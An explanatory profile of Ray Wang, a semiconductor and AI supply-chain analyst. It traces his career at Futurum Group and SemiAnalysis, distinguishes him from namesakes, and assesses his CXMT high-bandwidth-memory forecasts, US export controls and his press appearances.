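# Ray Wang, semiconductor and AI supply-chain analyst: career, published work and press record

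## Who Ray Wang is, what he covers and who shares his name

Ray Wang is an industry analyst who covers memory chips, the AI hardware supply chain, and US policy on selling technology to China. He works at SemiAnalysis, a research firm specialising in semiconductors and AI infrastructure. Before that he was a research director at Futurum Group, a technology research and advisory firm, which announced his hiring in June 2025. He is not R "Ray" Wang, the founder of Constellation Research, who has a much longer public career but also talks about Nvidia and appears on some of the same television channels.

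### What an industry analyst sells

An industry analyst studies companies and markets for a research firm, which sells the findings to clients who use them to make decisions. The public sees the analyst's press quotations and free articles, which also advertise the paid research.

Futurum's clients are largely companies. In the press release on Wang's appointment, Futurum Group (2025) counted more than 415 of them worldwide and said it provides research, market data, advice and media. On the page for its chip practice, *Semiconductors, Supply Chain, & Emerging Tech*, Futurum Group also offers custom research, either for a client's internal use or for the client to share with the market. For the latter, it promises "turnkey activation and amplification" through its own media. Futurum can therefore cover a chip company in one article and publish another that the company commissioned.

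Wang's author page at Futurum Group, for example, lists an October 2025 brief on hybrid bonding, a technique for joining chips directly to one another, alongside pieces on Micron's earnings and AMD's deal with OpenAI. Futurum developed the brief "in partnership with Applied Materials", which makes chipmaking equipment. A note on quarterly earnings doesn't involve a company with a commercial interest in the subject in the same way, though the partnership doesn't make the brief wrong.

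SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter but sells its market models separately, to institutions. The one closest to Wang's subject is SemiAnalysis' *Memory Model*, an Excel workbook with quarterly data from 2022 and forecasts to 2030 for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, phones and servers. The method is easy to follow in outline:

- Start with the number of silicon wafers each factory can process.
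- Convert wafers into bits of memory, using the size of each chip and the share of chips that work.
- Estimate demand separately, from shipments of servers, phones and PCs.
- Forecast prices from the gap between the two.

SemiAnalysis says the buyers are investors, data centre operators, device makers and chip companies. They also get support calls, and the firm promises them updates from the lead analyst when something important happens in the industry. It also sells consulting and technical due diligence. In a job advertisement for networking equipment analysts, the firm asks recruits to build direct sources at cloud companies and vendors and, in time, to brief clients themselves. If the memory team works the same way, some of its analysts' information comes from companies they write about.

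People buy memory forecasts because the market swings sharply. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) explains that a new DRAM factory takes years to build while demand can change overnight, so a shortage sets off a wave of construction that tends to finish after the shortage has passed. After the Windows PC boom of the early 1990s, prices fell by more than 60%. About 20 significant companies made DRAM then, compared with three or four now. An investor who spots the turn a quarter early can make a lot of money, and so can a phone maker that locks in its supply before prices double.

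Clients who trade on an analyst's forecasts give the firm a strong reason to get them right, probably a stronger one than newspaper readers do. But outsiders can't audit the forecasts. The free part of *Memory Mania* ends after its history of past booms, and only subscribers can read its forecasts of supply and price and its discussion of when the boom will end. Several of the free charts carry the sales department's address. The firm also sells memory data, so it loses nothing if the public comes to think memory is the most important market in the world. A sensible reader treats a quoted figure as an informed estimate, notes its date, and checks what it measures, since a company's share of memory bits can differ a good deal from its share of revenue. A second estimate from a firm with different customers also helps.

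### Memory, packaging and export controls

AI accelerators, chips that train and run AI models, do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. A faster processor with the same memory would spend more of its time waiting for data. Futurum Group, Wang's previous firm, argued in a report he worked on that bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, often limits the training of a model more than raw computing power does.

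The industry uses high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, to move data between memory and processor faster and with less energy. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with a very large number of short connections between the two. HBM is expensive. In *Export Controls and HBM*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2024, Wang put it at about half the total cost of Nvidia's H100 accelerator.

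Making HBM requires DRAM, a base die (the chip at the bottom of the stack, which manages data traffic) and packaging, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025). The technology has advanced from HBM2 through HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4. In November 2025 the best accelerators in use had HBM3E, and Nvidia had chosen HBM4 for its next line, Rubin.

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for 97% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. It places ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, at the second generation of HBM. The same three companies also dominate the wider memory market, as Chen (2026) notes in *How long can memory's AI-driven boom last?*. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories, so an AI boom also affects people who have no interest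 in AI. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, links demand for HBM to memory shortages across industries.

Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one part. In the dominant method, CoWoS, the packager sets the HBM stacks and the processor side by side on a thin slab of silicon full of fine wiring, then mounts the slab on a base. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC held roughly 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity when Wang wrote in 2024. He thought the step got too little attention as a bottleneck. That is a fair point, because a country could make decent processors and memory and still have trouble putting them together at scale.

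US export controls apply at each of these stages. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. Its packages of October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024 had already hampered Chinese AI development when it added controls on HBM on December 2, 2024. The December package also restricted more chipmaking equipment, including tools for making and packaging HBM, and put over 140 Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

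If Washington blocked only finished accelerators, Chinese firms such as Huawei could design their own and buy Korean memory for them. Blocking the memory as well prevents this, and blocking the tools makes it harder for CXMT to supply the memory instead. Many of the tools have several uses, so a limit on etching or lithography equipment can slow the production of processors and memory as well as packaging. The rules also bind companies outside the United States. Samsung, by Wang's account, earned a fifth of its 2024 HBM revenue in China, and the December rule banned those sales.

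Since then the controls have expanded from goods towards services. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also identifies third-party data centres as the main target. Anything Wang said about the controls in 2024 or 2025 therefore concerns an earlier set of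 rules.

### The other Wangs

R "Ray" Wang is the founder, chairman and principal analyst of Constellation Research, a Silicon Valley advisory firm. He covers business software and how large companies adopt new technology. Constellation Research's *Media Kit 2026* (2026) lists his coverage areas as Matrix Commerce, New C-Suite, Tech Optimization & Modernization and Future of Work, the firm's own names for topics relevant to chief executives and chief information officers. He was previously a founding partner of Altimeter Group, another research firm. On his blog, A Software Insider's Point of View, he also mentions executive roles at Forrester Research, Oracle and Deloitte, and two books on digital business, published in 2015 and 2021.

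R "Ray" Wang hosts DisrupTV, a weekly webcast, with Vala Afshar. According to his Constellation Research page, he also frequently gives interviews to the Wall Street Journal, Fox Business, CNBC, Yahoo Finance, Cheddar and Bloomberg. The outlets Futurum Group listed for the semiconductor analyst include CNN, Nikkei Asia, Science, TaiwanPlus and CNBC, so a CNBC clip captioned "Ray Wang" could show either man.

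The topic alone doesn't always show which Ray Wang is meant, because the Constellation founder also covers Nvidia and AI chips. Posts under his name at Constellation Research include a preview of Nvidia's earnings in August 2025, when his namesake was writing about AI chips for Futurum. That November, he discussed Google's specialised AI chips and the challenge they pose to Nvidia, according to Yahoo Entertainment's *Constellation's Wang on Google-Nvidia Chips Rivalry* (2025). The founder's initial isn't a reliable guide either, because broadcasters drop it. Even in Constellation's own notice of an interview with the Chinese state channel CGTN in December 2025, his name appears simply as "Ray Wang".

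Their handles on X, formerly Twitter, differ by one character. The Constellation founder uses @rwang0 and has about 145,000 followers, while the semiconductor analyst uses @rwang07. Dropping the 7 in a transcript or copied post credits the analyst's remark to the founder.

Raymond Wang, an assistant professor of international relations at Boston University, is a political scientist with a doctorate from MIT. His faculty page, *Raymond Wang*, describes research on how China bends existing international rules to its purposes, its economic statecraft (the use of trade and investment as instruments of foreign policy), and how it develops its own technology, especially for military use. That last subject is close to export controls, so a citation to "R. Wang" on Chinese technology policy could plausibly mean him, though he and the analyst are easier to tell apart on television.

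SemiAnalysis has another analyst named Wang. According to its *Konrad Wang* page, he is based in New York and writes stock-focused research for institutional clients, so "Wang of SemiAnalysis" is ambiguous without a first name.

### How to place a quotation

The best first clue to which Ray Wang is being quoted is his affiliation. Constellation Research indicates the software analyst, while Futurum or SemiAnalysis next to the full name Ray Wang indicates the semiconductor analyst. When the reporter names no firm, or the affiliation looks odd, the date can help. The semiconductor analyst was independent before June 2025 (ChinaTalk introduced him in 2024 as "a Washington-based analyst"), then at Futurum, and at SemiAnalysis by February 2026. If a new quotation still lists him at Futurum, the affiliation is probably out of date. Brendan Burke now signs most of Futurum's chip research.

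The next clue is the subject, and narrower subjects are more useful. A Ray Wang quoted on HBM generations, DRAM prices or CXMT's factories is probably the semiconductor analyst, while one quoted on enterprise software or the job of a chief information officer is probably the Constellation founder. Remarks on Nvidia's share price don't help identify the speaker. If the article links to an X account, the full handle, including the last digit, shows which Ray Wang it is.

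Webull's *Forget Micron And SanDisk*, a news story on the brokerage's site, covers a CNBC interview with "SemiAnalysis analyst Ray Wang" about CXMT's position against SK Hynix. Both men appear on CNBC, but the firm and subject together safely identify this one as the semiconductor analyst. A clip about Nvidia's results captioned "Ray Wang, tech analyst", with no firm or handle, would fail every check and should be credited to neither man until the original broadcast is found.

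## Education and employment: what the records show

Wang's career since mid-2025 is easy to document because two research firms have published work under his name. Almost all the information about earlier years comes from two short Futurum biographies, one at the end of Futurum Group's press release of June 17, 2025, and the other on an undated web page, *Advanced Packaging and HBM Capacity Remain Key Bottleneck for Global Compute*, which looks ahead to the second half of 2025. Firms tend to print what a new hire gives them, so both biographies are probably Wang's own account after some editing. Copies of the press release on other sites repeat the same text and add no further evidence.

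In this table, "confirmed" means that the organisation itself, or work Wang signed at the time, shows the connection.

| Affiliation | Dates | Support |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | Unknown | No record found |
| Work in South Korea and Taiwan | Before Georgetown | Press release, plus an author note from April 2025 |
| Georgetown University, M.S. in Foreign Service | Unknown | Both biographies |
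| DGA Group (DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group) | Unknown | Both biographies |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Unknown | Both biographies |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Unknown | Press release only |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Unknown | Web biography only |
| Independent analyst | By December 2024, until Futurum | Writing confirmed by signed work; clients in press release only |
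| Futurum Group | Appointment announced June 17, 2025; last listed article November 13, 2025 | Confirmed by the firm and by signed work |
| SemiAnalysis | Earliest byline found February 6, 2026 | Confirmed by signed work |

### Seoul, Taipei and Georgetown

Before Georgetown, according to Futurum Group's press release, Wang spent time in South Korea and Taiwan working on semiconductors, global supply chains and the geopolitics of Asia. The release gives no employers or dates. The author note to *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, his April 2025 article for ChinaTalk, names the cities as Taipei and Seoul. In the article, he mentions recent private discussions with Korean analysts who cover memory. He clearly had contacts in the Korean industry by then, but what job he had held there remains unknown.

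Both biographies credit him with Georgetown's master's degree in foreign service and give his focus there as technology and global business. This is a degree in international affairs rather than engineering. It fits how he presented himself in the spring of 2025, when ChinaTalk's note listed US-China economic and technological statecraft first among his interests, then Chinese foreign policy, then the chip and AI industries of China, South Korea and Taiwan. Two months later, Futurum listed the global semiconductor industry first, with technology policy and US-China relations as additional specialities. His interests are unlikely to have changed much in two months, but the new order better suited the technology companies that Futurum sells to.

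Neither biography gives the year of the degree, and two searches for his name at Georgetown found no page about him. The lack of a page is weak evidence against the claim, since many people with master's degrees never appear on a university's website. The university could confirm the degree.

Neither biography names the subject or university of Wang's first degree, though he presumably has one, since a master's programme normally requires a bachelor's degree. He could be confused with James Wang, an ITIF fellow who works on US-China technology competition and semiconductor export controls and studies in the same Georgetown programme. James Wang's ITIF profile lists a B.A. in political science and philosophy from the University of Toronto. They are different people, because James Wang was still working towards the Georgetown degree in 2026, a year after Futurum credited Ray Wang with holding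 it.

### Three Washington employers, or four

According to the press release, Wang has worked at "leading consulting firms and think tanks" in Washington, including DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, CSIS and the Carnegie Endowment. The web biography lists DGA Group, CSIS and ITIF.

The two DGA names almost certainly refer to the same employer. Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy that advises companies on foreign governments and markets, is part of DGA Group. CSIS and Carnegie are think tanks that work mainly on foreign policy and security, while ITIF specialises in technology policy.

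The switch from Carnegie to ITIF is harder to explain. Wang can't have joined ITIF between the two versions, because both describe his career before Futurum. He may have worked at all four organisations, with each biography omitting one. The press release introduces its list with "including", so the list may be incomplete. Alternatively, Wang may never have worked at Carnegie, and somebody corrected the press release's mistake on the website. That would explain why the first two names match and only the last one differs.

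ITIF has slightly better support. The web biography was still online in October 2026, and Wang had several months at Futurum to have any mistake corrected, whereas a press release usually isn't changed after it goes out. But the biography also seems to have been written around the time he arrived, since it refers to the analysis and advisory work he "will conduct". The two versions may have been written only weeks apart, and it isn't certain which came first.

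Neither biography gives a job title or length of service for any of these posts. Futurum's web page calls them "research and advisory roles" in semiconductors, emerging technologies and macroeconomic policy, which could mean anything from a summer internship to several years on staff. Graduate students in Washington often take short placements (James Wang holds his ITIF fellowship while studying at Georgetown), so having three or four employers doesn't necessarily mean a long career before 2024.

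One search for Ray Wang's name at CSIS and one at ITIF found no page about him. This is weak evidence that he didn't work there, because think tanks often remove the profiles of interns and junior staff when they leave. The searches didn't cover Carnegie or DGA, so their sites could still have a staff list or publication that settles the matter. Until one turns up, a short biography of Wang can cite Futurum for his DGA and CSIS affiliations and should leave out Carnegie and ITIF.

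### Working independently

According to the press release, Wang was an independent semiconductor and technology analyst immediately before joining Futurum, advising technology firms and institutional investors on industry developments, regulation and geopolitics. The release names no clients, which is normal for this kind of work.

Wang's articles from the period support part of this account. ChinaTalk named no employer in its introduction to his December 2024 article or in its April 2025 author note. In the April article, Wang estimates shipments of the H20, Nvidia's accelerator for the Chinese market, using his own "supply chain checks" on companies that package and test chips. Investors pay for that kind of information, but the article doesn't show that he had paying clients.

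At the end he thanks Lennart Heim of RAND, Kyle Chan of Princeton, Sihao Huang of Oxford and Sravan Kundojjala of SemiAnalysis for feedback. So he already knew someone at SemiAnalysis, his future employer, about ten months before his earliest known byline there. He was still citing the firm as an outsider would, quoting one of its old forecasts about CXMT alongside other firms' estimates.

Wang also had his own Substack newsletter, *SemiPractice*. The newsletter directory Reletter counts 14 issues and puts the launch about two years before June 2026, or around mid-2024. It lists the frequency as twice weekly, but 14 issues over that period is less than one a month.

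The newsletter doesn't reliably show when Wang stopped working independently. Its tagline describes an "independent lens" on chips, but he was still publishing it in late September 2025, three months after Futurum announced his appointment. One of the last issues covers Micron's results for the final quarter of its 2025 financial year. Futurum published an analysis of the same results on September 26, signed by Wang and the firm's chief executive, Daniel Newman.

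### Research director at Futurum

Futurum Group appointed Wang as a research director and head of its semiconductor practice. His main duty was to lead its work on data centre semiconductors and to advise clients on trends in computing power, how companies were deploying it and what was limiting supply. Futurum called him "incoming" in its press release, so he probably started shortly after June 17, 2025. Newman, the chief executive, praised Wang's "level of influence" and "trusted reputation" in the release, but he was not a neutral judge because he was announcing a new hire.

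The press release has "Semiconductors and Emerging Technologies" in his title, and later Futurum pages insert "Supply Chain" between the two terms. Nothing suggests that the new wording reflected a promotion or a change of job.

His published work matches the description. Wang's *Data Center Semiconductor Market Is Set to Exceed $500 Billion in 2029* presents the firm's forecast for the market he had been hired to cover. In November 2025 he introduced Silicon Tracker, a Futurum dataset on the AI hardware supply chain. He also covered policy. Futurum's *Can AWS's New AI Infrastructure Offering Stand Out from Its Competitors?* lists his report on Washington's withdrawal of waivers for memory makers operating in China.

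Wang also had to comment quickly on company news. His author page at Futurum lists 12 pieces between September 24 and November 13, 2025, including four dated October 6 or 7. That is about one every four days, so many were bound to be short reactions to announcements.

The list on his Futurum author page ends on November 13. He spent about five months at the firm if he left soon afterwards, and at most about seven and a half if he left before his first SemiAnalysis byline. No departure notice has turned up, and the author page can't establish exactly when he left, since a firm may publish finished work after its author leaves.

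Brendan Burke has since taken over the role in practice. Futurum's *Semiconductors, Supply Chain, & Emerging Tech*, the page for Wang's old team, lists Burke as research director and doesn't mention Wang. Burke's articles there go back to at least April 2026. In July he presented a new forecast for data centre chips, $1.2 trillion by 2030, so he has taken over the market forecast too. Wang's old web biography still listed him as a research director in October 2026.

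### The move to SemiAnalysis

The earliest SemiAnalysis byline found for Wang is on the February 2026 article about the memory shortage by Patel and colleagues, where he is the second of five authors. It appeared 12 weeks after his last listed piece at Futurum. He probably joined SemiAnalysis before the article appeared, because it draws on the firm's internal memory model. December 2025 or January 2026 is a reasonable guess. An announcement on his X account, if he made one, could narrow the date.

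By June 23, 2026, Wang was listed first on a SemiAnalysis article, ahead of Myron Xie and the firm's founder, Dylan Patel. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* covers a company that Wang had already been following for ChinaTalk. His new position in the byline suggests that he led the work, although SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how it orders its authors.

The date of the move also affects who deserves credit for earlier forecasts. In a later article, Wang and colleagues write that "we were the first to describe the memory shortage", referring to late 2024. Wang was an independent analyst then, and his ChinaTalk article from that December is about export controls. "We" refers to SemiAnalysis, so credit for the early forecast belongs to the firm and whoever worked on it at the time, even though Wang's name is on the later article.

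Wang's exact job at SemiAnalysis is less clear than his job at Futurum. SemiAnalysis publishes profiles of some staff. Its profile of Myron Xie, for example, gives Xie's title, education and responsibility for the firm's forecasts of AI accelerators and high-bandwidth memory. No similar page for Wang came up in searches. No source found so far says that he runs the firm's separate Memory Model, though the subjects he writes about might suggest it.

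Webull's story on his CNBC interview, from around July 2026, is the latest evidence found of him at the firm. The searches found no later change of employer, but they barely covered the autumn of 2026, so he may have left since then.

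## What he has published under his own name

Wang's estimate of how far CXMT trails the leading memory makers in HBM is the easiest part of his work to check. He published it twice under his own name, cutting it roughly in half the second time, and gave a version of it on television in July 2026. CXMT's record since then shows how accurate the estimate has been.

### Six to eight years, then three to four

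In December 2024, Wang compared the years in which companies began mass production of HBM2. Samsung started in 2016 and SK Hynix in 2018. CXMT had only just started, so he was in effect using 2024:

- Behind Samsung: 2024 − 2016 = 8 years
- Behind SK Hynix: 2024 − 2018 = 6 years

He also called this three generations, since the leaders had moved on through HBM2E and HBM3 to HBM3E.

A gap between launch dates measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. It leaves out cost, speed, volume and yield (the share of chips that work). It also doesn't predict when the follower will catch up, though Wang used it that way when he wrote that CXMT should reach the best existing HBM in roughly six to eight years. His estimate is right only if CXMT moves from HBM2 to HBM3E as fast as the leaders did, and by then the leaders will be selling something newer. Wang himself warned that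 limits on equipment could delay CXMT further, and that the gap would be hard to narrow if Chinese firms kept moving more slowly than their rivals.

Four months later, Wang put the gap at three to four years. CXMT was reportedly planning to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, four years after the leaders by his count. Hyundai Motor Securities, a Seoul brokerage, expected CXMT to follow with HBM3E in 2027, three years after the leaders began supplying it in 2024.

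Wang's estimate of CXMT's lag halved in four months because he replaced a date CXMT had met with dates it planned to meet. By his December method, the gap in April was still six to eight years, because HBM2 was still the most advanced HBM that CXMT mass-produced. The subtitle, "CXMT Now Just 3-4 Years Behind", presents the plan as already achieved.

The plan was also ambitious. CXMT meant to get from HBM2 to HBM3 in two years by skipping HBM2E, a transition that took the leaders six years. Wang thought the skip made commercial sense because most Chinese accelerators already had HBM2E and would soon need something better. He also took the plan seriously on technical grounds, because CXMT could already make DRAM on the production processes that HBM3 uses. HBM3E needs a finer process, which normally requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a chip-printing technology that export controls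 keep from China, but Micron had managed such a process without EUV in 2021.

Planned dates are even weaker evidence, because a company or broker can name a year before anyone knows whether enough of the chips will work, and new chips are late far more often than early. Wang's own article includes an example from January 2024, when SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT's HBM3E could begin shipping by mid-2025.

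His forecast was more cautious than his subtitle. He expected mass production of HBM3 to begin in the first half of 2026. He made no firm prediction for HBM3E but thought it unlikely to reach the market that year. He admitted that public data were limited and said Korean memory analysts had the same complaint. He also left out the steps that turn separate memory dies into a stack, such as bonding, reasoning that they would probably give Chinese firms less trouble.

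### What CXMT made in 2026

CXMT missed its target of mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026. It had placed no orders for mass production when Wccftech published *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, after that year's Semicon China trade show. Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* relayed similar doubts from the Korean press. On June 23, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-die HBM3 stacks and was having more trouble with twelve-die stacks. They modelled a yield of 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking and packaging, for a combined yield of about 25%.

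They also saw a growing chance that CXMT would drop HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, which was a good call. Around the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two unnamed people as saying that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and that 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production within two months. But Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by November 25.

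CXMT has therefore not met the 2026 date for HBM3, and there is no sign that it will in the few weeks left. Wang was too optimistic about HBM3. He may have been a little too pessimistic about HBM3E, which CXMT may be selling in small amounts by the end of the year.

This makes the gap hard to measure by launch dates. If limited production of HBM3E counts as a launch, CXMT is only about two years behind. But one of Reuters' sources said the chip performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests, which would make the gap about four years. If only volume production counts, CXMT has yet to launch, and its "mass production" of HBM2 in 2024 must have been small too. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it was using about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, less than 2%.

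In his latest estimate, given to CNBC in July 2026, Wang put CXMT four years behind SK Hynix. He also said that CXMT had about 10% of the world's DRAM output measured in bits. Webull's story on the interview doesn't include his reasoning for the four-year figure. He had estimated about the same gap fifteen months earlier, so by his estimates CXMT has kept pace with SK Hynix but hasn't caught up any further. Given the test results, four years is a reasonable summary.

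Other estimates are close. Industry officials put CXMT three to four years behind the Korean makers, according to The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026). Rolf Bulk of Futurum, whom CNBC also interviewed, put the gap at two to three generations in Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026). These estimates may not all be independent. AI Frontiers also gives three to four years, and it credits "one analysis" for its remark that CXMT has enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. That remark closely matches a sentence in Wang's April 2025 article.

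The 10% figure looks sound. The June article puts CXMT's share of bits at 9% in 2025, rising to 12% in 2027, and Reuters, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports a 10% share of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The two measures are consistent because CXMT charged only 5% to 10% less than its rivals in the first quarter.

The four-year lag may not stay steady. In ChinaTalk's follow-up to Wang's article, Aqib Zakaria thought CXMT's DRAM was good enough for HBM3 and that the company could probably get as far as HBM4 with older lithography machines. After that he expected trouble, because the memory dies would need EUV and the base die would need an advanced logic process that China's chipmakers struggle to run. If he is right, CXMT could keep the same lag for another generation or so and then fall further behind, which a comparison of launch dates can't show.

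The evidence on the stacking steps, which Wang set aside in 2025, is mixed. In June 2026 he and his colleagues called die stacking "the major obstacle" for CXMT's HBM, but in their yield model CXMT loses far more chips before stacking than during it.

### Slower and costlier, but not stopped

In December 2024, Wang wrote that export controls would lead to a "hardware bottleneck" for Chinese AI firms. He expected the firms to begin to feel it in late 2025 or 2026, once they had used up the chips and tools they had bought in advance. He didn't think controls could block China entirely, but wrote that they would "force progress through costlier, slower, and more challenging paths".

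Wang blamed China's lag in HBM more on underinvestment than on export controls. HBM earned so little before the AI boom that Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019, and CXMT seems to have skipped it for the same reason. A company can correct underinvestment, and the controls give CXMT a motive to do so. Chinese accelerator makers that can't buy Korean memory need a local supplier, which brings CXMT customers and government money. But Wang also pointed out that Chinese chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, mostly from Samsung. The three leading HBM makers would earn far more from HBM than CXMT and could spend it on the next generation.

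Events in 2026 fit Wang's view, but so would almost any result short of a complete halt. Reuters describes an intense shortage of AI memory in China. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, and one source expects CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of inexperience, since even the leading makers, who can buy any tool they like, lose chips to cracking and heat when they stack HBM4 twelve high.

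AI Frontiers, in February 2026, put much more of China's progress down to gaps in the rules that Washington could close:

- The government left a month between announcing the HBM ban and enforcing it, and Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung HBM chips in that time.
- Japanese and Dutch toolmakers have exemptions, so they can still sell China older lithography machines.
- The rules don't cover tools for hybrid bonding, which future generations of HBM will probably need.
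- CXMT is not on the Entity List. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that depends on China for 45% of its revenue.

The paper recommends that the United States add CXMT to the list and press the Dutch government to stop the lithography company ASML from servicing its machines in China.

Wang would probably agree with some of this. In April 2025 he called a possible Entity List designation "a major risk" for CXMT, so he evidently thought that tighter rules would hurt the company. The disagreement is over how much of CXMT's progress depends on foreign equipment that Washington and its allies could still withhold. Its progress in making memory dies depends a good deal on such equipment, which comes from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Stacking depends on it less. Zakaria found that Chinese firms already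 sell etching tools for the vertical connections through a stack, and he attributed CXMT's bonding problems to materials and practice. Closing the gaps would probably slow CXMT's move to finer DRAM but have little effect on its stacking.

Wang's recent work gives some support to what AI Frontiers says about smuggling. AI Frontiers describes a scheme in which Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it, and says SemiAnalysis judged that this route had closed. Four months later, Wang and colleagues wrote in an article that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through third countries, sometimes inside partly assembled modules. His current view of the rules is most likely in the article's section on CXMT's equipment under export controls, but only paying subscribers can read that section.

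### Counting Nvidia's H20

In the April 2025 article, Wang also estimated, from supply chain checks in early March, that Nvidia was on course to ship about 1.4 million H20s to China that year. A separate calculation gave about 600,000 by June. He thought China had received more than a million H20s since shipments began in the second quarter of 2024.

The H20 has less than a sixth of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, but it was in demand because it has more memory and bandwidth. These suit it to running models that have already been trained, and Chinese demand for that had jumped with DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models.

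Nobody can test Wang's projection of 1.4 million, because Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and the conditions he had assumed for the year no longer held. The findings from his checks also changed within weeks, from a significant fall in orders in the mid-January data to rising orders by early February. He acknowledged that buyers might have been rushing to order before a ban, in which case the March pace would have overstated normal demand.

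A smaller figure attributed to him, from July 2025, is $5 billion to $6 billion, based on 500,000 H20s at $10,000 to $12,000 each. No signed article containing it has been found, so it carries less weight than the April figures, for which he at least described his method.

### Market forecasts and other writing

Wang wrote the ChinaTalk articles alone, and both are free to read. Much of his later work is co-written or partly behind a paywall.

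| Work | Authors | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, data centre chip forecast, August 2025 | Wang, for Futurum | Summary free, full report for subscribers |
| Futurum, data centre chip forecast, November 2025 | Wang, for Futurum | Summary free, full reports for subscribers |
| Patel and colleagues, memory shortage, February 2026 | Wang second of five | History free, forecasts paid |
| Wang and colleagues, CXMT, June 2026 | Wang first of six | Long free part, equipment section paid |

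The two Futurum forecasts are easy to confuse. In August 2025, Wang put the market for data centre chips, including networking, at $583 billion in 2029. Futurum's *GPUs Cornerstone, XPUs Rise* (2025), published that November, gives $546 billion for the same year. It covers only GPUs, CPUs and XPUs, the custom AI chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, so the lower figure isn't a cut. Subtracting the second forecast from the first leaves $33 billion for everything else in 2025 and $37 billion in 2029, which would mean hardly any growth for networking during a construction boom. Futurum more likely raised its forecast for processors between August and November.

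The figures in the November release are inconsistent and should be used with care. It gives an annual growth rate of 29%, but growth from $62 billion in 2022 to $546 billion seven years later is about 36% a year. It also describes XPU growth of 23% as "outpacing" GPU growth of 29%.

Both forecasts now look low compared with the one in Futurum's *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026), by Wang's successor Brendan Burke. Burke's forecast also counts memory chips. Without them, his total for 2025 is about $224 billion, close to the $232 billion in the November release. But his 2030 figures for GPUs, XPUs and CPUs add up to $952 billion, and the market would have to grow by 74% in a single year to reach that from Wang's 2029 figure.

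His other work on Futurum's site includes earnings notes on Intel, Arm and Lattice, written with Daniel Newman. Apart from his jobs and SemiPractice, he has written about HBM for Nomad Semi, a semiconductor newsletter.

At SemiAnalysis, Wang has written about the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues found that earlier booms tended to peak and reverse within one or two years, and argued that this one would be bigger and last longer. In the June article, Wang and colleagues forecast that DRAM supply would fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027. They think investors worry too much that CXMT will flood the market. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, while its prices rose by about 57%, so its record revenue came mainly from the shortage. CXMT still spends over 30% more than the three leaders to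 make each bit of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory.

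## Where he is quoted and how he is identified

Futurum published two lists of news outlets where Wang had appeared. A June 2025 press release lists CNBC, CNN, MarketWatch, Nikkei Asia, Business Insider, Science, Fast Company and TaiwanPlus. His biography on Futurum's website lists five outlets, including two that are not in the release, the South China Morning Post and the Wall Street Journal. The biography says his "works and comments" have appeared in these outlets, but not whether he wrote for any of them or only spoke to their reporters. Neither list gives dates, headlines or links, and Futurum has an interest in making its analyst look prominent.

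Searches have linked him to dated coverage at CNN, CNBC and the South China Morning Post, three of the ten outlets. Bloomberg, which is on neither list, gave him the longest interview. Reuters is also on neither list, and a brief search found no Reuters article that quotes him. One may exist, because newspapers and websites often reprint agency stories under their own names.

The South China Morning Post's page of coverage about him, *Ray Wang*, lists five articles. The CNN story is Liu's *Samsung profit tumbles as it struggles to catch up in the AI chip race*. The Bloomberg interview is an episode of the Odd Lots podcast, *Ray Wang on How AI Is Causing DRAM Prices to Surge*.

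| Date | Outlet | Subject | Wang's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2025 | South China Morning Post | Idle AI data centres in China; return of the H20 | Listed on his topic page |
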